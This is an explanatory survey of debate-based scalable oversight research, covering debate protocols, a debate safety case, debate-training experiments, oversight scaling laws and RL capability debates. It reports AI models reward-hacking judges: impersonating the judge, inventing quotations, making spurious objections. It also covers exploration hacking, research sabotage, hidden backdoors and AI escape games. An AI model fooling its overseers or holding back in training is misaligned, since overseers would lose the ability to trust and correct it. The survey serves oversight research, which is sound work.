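Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in debates between people. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers.

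Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number $N$ is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no published method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt{N}$ into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten statements is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which.

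Bob has to guess which range to pick, and Alice divides his choice into ten smaller ones. After about 300 rounds, one number remains. The judge confirms that it does not divide $N$, so Alice wins. Bob's chance of guessing correctly every time was about 1 in $10^{300}$.

In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but most real disputes have no such test. Letting Bob win by saying there must be an error somewhere would not help, because he could say the same about a sound argument.

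### Making the debater write everything down

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. She can no longer argue that $N$ has no factors by dividing up the possibilities, because the full list would be too long to write out. Bob reads every step, and if he objects to one, the judge checks only that step. The protocol also includes questions to separate copies of each debater that cannot see the exchange, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

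Doubly-efficient debate is so called because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. If an argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to $T \log T$, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with $T$.

A further condition is needed because human judgement varies from person to person. If the probability of each judgement changes by some amount, the probability of the final conclusion must change by at most $K$ times that amount, where $K$ is a modest constant. For example, an AI might review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if about three in four of them agree with her.

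With this kind of noise, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of judgements does not depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with $K^2$. The formula in the published protocol gives tens of millions of judgements for a single objection even when $K = 1$, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

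The larger drawback is that Alice has to produce the complete argument. The method therefore covers work that people could check if they had enough time, such as a very long contract, but not conclusions for which no argument of manageable length exists.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, goes back to following a single branch but gives Bob an easier job.

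1. Alice splits her claim into several sub-claims.
2. Bob does not have to find the false one. He estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that sub-claim until a person can judge what remains. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she has named the direction of the error correctly.

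In the factoring example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she cannot show that any of his estimates is unreasonable, and hiding an error from both sides no longer helps her.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who can answer all the sub-questions wins against any Bob, and that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average. The computation Bob needs is a multiple of Alice's, and that multiple contains the factor $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and more than ten billion for ten, so the method is only practical if Alice splits her claims into very few parts.

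The guarantee for an honest Alice also requires a stable argument. If each sub-answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of changing, then the conclusion must satisfy

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$. Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning the conclusion means reversing a quarter of the supporting studies, so $\rho = 4$. In a proof with ten steps that must all be right, one error is enough, and $\rho = 10$.

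When Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is correct. This protects the judge from false conclusions but loses some true ones. The protocol is poorly suited to long deductions because everything in them depends on every step. The guaranteed reward for honesty also shrinks quickly as debates get longer. It is $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a debate with $d$ levels, so when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, training would have to detect a difference as small as 1/4,096.

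The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the mistake, and a revision from July 2026 corrects it.

### Checking a random part

The same three researchers, with others, published a simpler protocol in October 2026 in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice again splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick one part at random for further debate, with odds that depend on the structure of the argument.

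Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when in fact most of the 99 do not. She must be wrong about at least a quarter of the 66, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error if he picks one of them at random. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

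If each of those papers rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. With $\rho = 4$ at every level, one run catches a false conclusion with probability at least $1/4^3$, or 1/64. About 300 runs, each ending in one human judgement, would catch it 99% of the time.

This guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question instead of on average, and because honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of judgements at least proportional to $\rho^d$. With 50 supporting papers out of 99 at each level, $\rho$ is 50, and three levels would take on the order of 125,000 judgements. Using fewer judgements would require some knowledge of how people's judgements relate to each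 other.

### From honest debates to an honest system

Even if honesty wins debates, developers still have to show that the system they deploy is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes how they might do so. A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. The system in this sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

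The argument has four parts:

- Training has brought the debaters close to best play.
- Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
- That share stays small while the agent is in use.
- So few errors cannot cause a disaster in this setting.

The main threat to the first part is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, a debater might hide a strong objection from people by never using it. One possible test is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably guarantee against exploration hacking.

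The second part needs stable questions, a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and judges without systematic errors. Random errors should largely cancel out over many debates. A debater must also be able to defend the truth step by step, which may not be possible for a good researcher's sense of which experiment to try. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the last step would miss the change.

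For the third part, the developers keep running debates on every answer and action while the agent is in use, and regularly retrain it on the results. This works only if the agent can do little damage between updates. For the fourth part, the developers assume the worst about the remaining errors. If 1% of 1,000 actions are bad, they must assume that the agent chose those ten to do as much combined harm as possible. An isolated research agent might pass this test, but an agent that could cause a disaster with one action would not.

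Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticises such safety cases for departing from practice in other safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, not mainly to justify a finished product.

Developers also want more than correct answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can be honest and follow the rules while using the transcript to disclose information it should keep private. For premise 5, this means that debate can correct only behaviour that the question covers and the judge scores.

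## Experiments in training by debate

The theory describes debaters who play close to their best, but a real model has to learn to play that well. Most experiments have skipped this learning and instead had finished models argue over a question, then measured whether a judge reached better verdicts. These run-time tests take few resources and can show whether a judge makes good use of an argument. But a finished model has not practiced fooling that particular judge, while training gives it many thousands of attempts to find out what works.

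### The first attempts

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early success. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories, with one copy defending the right answer and the other defending a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and nearly doubled the number of words the debaters quoted. Training a "consultant" to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate.

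Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to this result, since the judge did just as well after a single round, in which neither debater could respond to the other. The debaters may have helped mainly by quoting a text that the judge could not see. A judge that can read a whole proof but misses the flaw needs a different kind of help.

OpenAI tried a related game to make models' solutions easier to check, using school mathematics problems with known answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong solutions in its sneaky role. As training went on, people with limited time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, but the sneaky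 solutions fooled them more often.

The game also made the prover less accurate. It solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids most of it by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver trains only for correctness, and the translator rewrites its solution in a form that is easier to check, keeping the same answer. In a small test, the pair scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%), while a model trained with the ordinary game scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

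### Google DeepMind's experiment

In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported a much closer test of the original proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The team hid the true answers from training and used them only to measure the results. Each debate has four steps.

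1. The policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, receives a competition mathematics problem. It reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The same model, now acting as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If a share $r$ of the votes favours the solver, the solver's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1 - r$.
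4. The update trains the policy in both roles. The judge stays frozen.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. For comparison, the team also trained the policy without a critic, and with the true answers as the reward.

To track the judge's reliability they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

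$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_a W_r - R_r W_a}{\sqrt{(R_a + R_r)(W_a + W_r)(R_a + W_a)(R_r + W_r)}}$$

$R_a$ and $R_r$ are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_a$ and $W_r$ are the same for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is right scores 0.

Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 68 of those and 8 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.59. If the solver learns to persuade the judge even when its answers are wrong, the judge might accept 74 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The judge's accuracy would fall only from 85% to 77%, but its MCC would fall to 0.24. The solver's average reward would rise from 0.76 to 0.96, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

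| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers, a gain of only 2 percentage points. The comparison rests on four runs with debate, three without a critic, and one with true answers. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

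More importantly, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer after its peak in the runs with a critic, whereas it fell steadily in the runs without one. The researchers could find each peak because they had the answers. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop, and would probably train past the peak.

The solver trained without a critic learned crude tricks. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and wrote comments in its solutions as though it were the judge or an opposing critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge or a critic in this way. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers trained with a critic did not end up with this set of tricks, although they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

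A trick like impersonation is dangerous partly because it works on almost any problem. The reward the policy earned from the judge carried over to new problems better than the reward it earned from true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are more specific to each problem than a judge's weaknesses are. Such a judge's errors are therefore correlated across questions, and when errors are correlated, a larger batch barely improves a majority vote.

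Slower training may account for some of debate's advantage. To keep the two roles stable, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly should take longer to discover tricks. However, accuracy in the debate runs levelled off about 40% of the way through and then held, so there was time for it to fall. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would help separate the effect of debate from that of slower training.

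### A weaker judge and an extra round

The team then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with a critic. The reply had made no difference in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, where the critic alone already kept the judge reliable.

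More argument from the stronger model partly compensated for a weaker judge, which is roughly what supporters of debate hope for. The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver answered with capital letters, bold type and accusations.

In another test, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, as when it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overcame the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This happened with or without a critic, so it is better evidence of the strength of the reward than of the effect of debate. An instruction in a prompt is also fairly easy to unlearn. Exploration hacking would be a harder test, and Brown, Kirch and colleagues have set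 out to build debaters that hold back in this way on certain topics.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The word limit on critiques was essential. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post about the same experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A likely reason is that right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward when the critic always wins.

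Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capitals and told the judge it must reject a solution because of its "catastrophic" flaw. Most had instructions to confirm correct solutions. Early in training they often did, but by the end they rarely conceded anything, because their reward came only from votes against the solver.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some dishonesty from the critic because they would deploy only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic therefore matters only through its effect on the solver. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. But a limit of 150 words also prevents an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

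A further experiment suggests that the critic can assess solutions better than it can convince the judge. The team froze the solver and used true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for sorting solutions into right and wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn which arguments work.

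Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a less favourable result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the reward hacking got worse. Accuracy can rise even as the hacking gets worse. Suppose the objections lead the judge to accept only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn more than the group's average, so training still favours them.

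Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks. Wells and colleagues used an easier set of problems, which their model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, could already solve and mark correctly in most cases. To leave room for improvement, they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, so it can increase its reward only by attacking correct work. The DeepMind model still had a lot to learn in both roles. The strict word limit may matter as much, because DeepMind's own critic dominated the game without it. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

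Stricter rules from the theory have not yet solved the problem either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with the prover-estimator protocol and carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they still report misaligned incentives.

### Whether the critic needs to learn

Self-play is worth using only if a critic that trains alongside the solver does better than a fixed one. The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for this advantage without doing any training. It had an already trained model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side picked the most successful of several attempts. This selection imitates the pressure of training, which also favours whatever wins.

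On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. But picking the most damaging critique instead of a typical one made almost no difference, so most of the benefit came from having a critic at all. Letting the solver reply improved results on programming and visual puzzles but made results worse on Lean proofs.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, training with a fixed critic went no better than training with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. Picking the best of several attempts treats each problem separately, so it cannot reveal a trick that a model would learn by practising on thousands of problems. A solver in training may also learn to get past a critic that never changes, much as KataGo's attackers learned to beat a frozen program. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis covered only 28 problems, and the group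 does not consider the matter settled. For now, the training result seems the better guide, though DeepMind mentions it only briefly.

### When a judge benefits from a critic

Run-time tests can still show which judges make good use of a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the stronger model's answer. In the baseline, the stronger model also argued for its answer unopposed. In the debates, another copy of that model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why.

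The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and counted how often the judge had itself worked through the problem.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
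|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said.

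Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two that did not help. A generation-verification gap is therefore not enough, and the critic must also have information that the judge lacks. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The first Qwen result also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, and the gain was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

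Where debate helped, its main effect in two of the three pairings was to stop the judge from approving wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong answer more harmful in training than withholding reward from a right one. Replies after the first critique changed almost nothing. A developer who only wants better verdicts could therefore ask for only one critique, after testing whether the critic is better than the judge.

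### People and models as judges

All the judges in those experiments were models, but Irving and colleagues originally intended the judges to be people. In October 2026 Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment. The researchers balanced each group so that about half its members started with a false belief about the general topic.

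| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A group of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% (could be chance) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who instead questioned a single consultant did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is smaller than it looks. Right answers rose from 38 out of 92 before the debate to 53 after it. Since there were only two statements to choose from, guessing after the debate would also have raised the score, from 41% to about 50%, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

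The vote gives stronger support and is consistent with the theoretical argument that a varied jury is harder to mislead. In a separate version, small groups discussed the debate afterwards, but this did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

The comparison with models is also less clear-cut than the paper's title, which says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments. The commercial models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or a false belief, which lowered their accuracy to about 50%, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o to 60.9%. Two other models rose by about a point and Claude Sonnet 4 fell slightly, but these three changes could be due to chance. The results vary so much between models that a developer would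 need to test the particular model used as judge, since a poor choice could do as badly as Gemma, whose accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing.

### Tasks with no answer key

All these experiments measured success against answers the researchers already knew. In mathematics and programming, a critic can often point to a specific wrong line or failing input, which the judge can then check. A flaw in a research plan may instead be a doubtful assumption or poor priorities, and competent people could disagree about whether it is a flaw. A persuasive but empty critique should be harder to dismiss when the judge can't check it by calculation. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. both leave open whether their results would carry over to such tasks.

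Training in the DeepMind experiment never used the true answers, but the researchers needed them to see that accuracy collapsed without a word limit. On a task with no answer key, they would have seen only that the critic was winning, which could equally mean that the solutions were bad. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing such tasks with a small policy and judge, and using a more powerful model as a substitute for the truth. That would detect tricks that fool only the small judge, but it would miss any weakness that the more powerful model shares. It also cannot be done when the model in training is already the most powerful one.

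Another, narrower limit of the mathematics results is that the judge and the accuracy measure considered only the final answer. A solution with faulty reasoning therefore counted as correct if its answer happened to be right. Even when a critic found the faulty step, the answer could be right, so the judge might still have to solve the problem to check it.

### Chains of overseers

As models improve, the gap in ability between the judge and the system it oversees could grow. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with this gap. They had many models play four games as the overseer and as its opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating in each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by whose replies people prefer. On that scale, a 400-point lead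 means people would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group by discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

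Debate looks far better than the rest, but random guessing would give a judge a score of 50%. The trend in the ratings is more encouraging, because on the main set of questions, models with greater general ability were better judges but no better at misleading judges as debaters. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, attackers improved faster than overseers.

These estimates already assume the best possible chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that an overseer has a lead of $a$ points against an equally able opponent. If the chain covers a total gap of $D$ points in $n$ equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is

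$$p(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}}\right)^{n}$$

With $a = 400$ and $D = 1{,}000$, direct oversight succeeds 3% of the time. If the gap is split into five steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 25% of the time. Splitting it into six steps slightly lowers the chain's success rate, because one more step can fail. If the overseer has no lead at equal ability, splitting the gap does not help.

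A useful chain therefore needs tasks that favour the overseer, and success rates at each step far above 76%. Even a chain of ten steps that each succeed 99% of the time would fail almost one time in ten. Engels and colleagues ran only single games, in which they prompted the opponents to deceive, and calculated the chains' success rates from the results. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which would probably be false if a system fooled its overseer, because that system would then oversee the next one.

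## Whether the ability is new and whether it carries over to unchecked tasks

Debate is meant to score work that has no checker. Premise 4 instead proposes training a system only on work that programs can check and relying on the skill to carry over to everything else. How far it carries over depends on what self-play adds to a model. If practice on programming puzzles mostly helps a model use mathematics it already absorbed from human text, its gains will stop once it can use all of that mathematics.

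### Many attempts at one problem

Researchers try to separate new ability from latent ability by letting a model attempt the same problem many times. The measure pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem per attempt will almost always fail on its first try. Over 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success (pass@256) is $1 - 0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, pass@1 rises from 2% to 60% because the model finds the solution sooner, but pass@256 hardly changes because the model could already find it.

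Training can even narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another, and training changes these chances to 60% and zero. Average pass@1 across the two problems rises from 1.5% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

The measure becomes less informative as $k$ grows. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. With an astronomical number of attempts, random typing would produce any proof.

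### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the starting models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

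Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The starting model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Distillation did expand the range of problems a model could solve, since a stronger teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would not have found.

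Training that only sharpens existing ability can still be valuable. Someone with a proof checker can pick the one correct answer out of 256. On tasks without a checker, such as giving medical advice, the user can't tell which answer is correct, so a model that is usually right the first time is far more useful than one that is right somewhere in a long list.

Several papers from 2026 report gains at larger $k$ too. *KARL* (2026) trained agents that search for information, and after a round of training they could solve some questions that the starting model had failed 16 times. However, a model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of these questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256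 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability and adds guidance from a teacher on them, so at least part of the new ability came from the teacher, as in distillation.

*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) added wrong drafts to the training prompts and improved pass@k at large $k$ on the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems. The paper describes this both as expanding the model's capability and as bringing out dormant abilities. It is hard to tell which description is right when the model could already produce a solution before training, but only extremely rarely.

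*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes the question as still debated. It cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that reinforcement learning needs exponentially more computation when the starting model's pass@k is poor. For example, if a proof needs 30 correct choices in a row and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in a billion attempts and almost never earn a reward. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of each correct choice to 80%, it will succeed about once in 800 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. A good curriculum could therefore teach a model to solve a problem that it would never solve through direct training. This is the best theoretical reason to expect new ability from self-play.

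### Coin tosses as rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right, and its score on MATH-500 still rose steeply.

| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answers in the right format | 13.8 |

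Random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones, but they often failed to improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can push a word's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 or fall to 0.08. A word with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so the limits favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which it does not run. The share of answers that do this rose from 65% to more than 90%, and the habit happens to go with better scores.

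Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected instead that Qwen had memorised test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a test released after the model. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. Correct rewards raised its performance above the ceiling they had measured for it, which is some evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability.

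Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. The experiment compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the model had begun training on curated, task-focused material. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

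Another of their tests replaced the questions with random words. Scores in some runs still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Training on random words can hardly have taught the model any mathematics, so it must have drawn out ability the model already had. However, the highest scores come from the best of many runs, and identifying the best run requires an answer key.

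Some of the reported gains may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the starting model's score. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. A better prompt or a more tolerant way of reading answers would have produced the same improvement. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty rewards and treat the cause of these gains as an open question. Faulty rewards can also do lasting damage. In one study they cover, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a school science test fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

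This makes many self-play results hard to interpret, because they come from Qwen models. If a model can gain 20 points from random rewards, a gain of 10 points from self-play does not show that the self-made tasks, or the program that marked them, contributed anything. A convincing experiment needs a control run with random rewards and a properly measured starting score, and its result should hold in more than one model family.

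### Self-play at equal sampling effort

Chae and colleagues gave the Absolute Zero models and their starting models the same number of attempts, $k$. The self-play models did better when $k$ was small and the starting models did better when it was large, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The self-play models' deficit at large $k$ was not statistically significant, so self-play may do better than ordinary reinforcement learning at preserving the range of problems a model can solve, but there was no sign that it had widened that range.

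They also argue mathematically that self-play cannot produce solutions that the starting model gives zero probability. This is true but rules out very little, because a language model gives every possible text some probability unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely words. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could have played any superhuman game by chance.

Other results have not passed this test. Bailey and colleagues' small theorem prover overtook a much larger one, but it had made far more attempts per problem. In the knights-and-knaves study, training barely changed the share of puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. This evidence suggests that self-play on pretrained language models has mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

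### Starting from nothing

A model without any pretraining has no latent ability for self-play to draw out. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started two small networks, a generator and a learner, from random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can, in principle, express any computation. Each program prints a sequence of bytes, and the learner practises predicting the next byte.

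If the generator earned its reward for sequences that are hard to predict, it could simply produce noise. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a sequence $y$ for pushing the learner further along the path that it has been following:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y; \theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{e/2} - \theta_e) \right\rangle\right|$$

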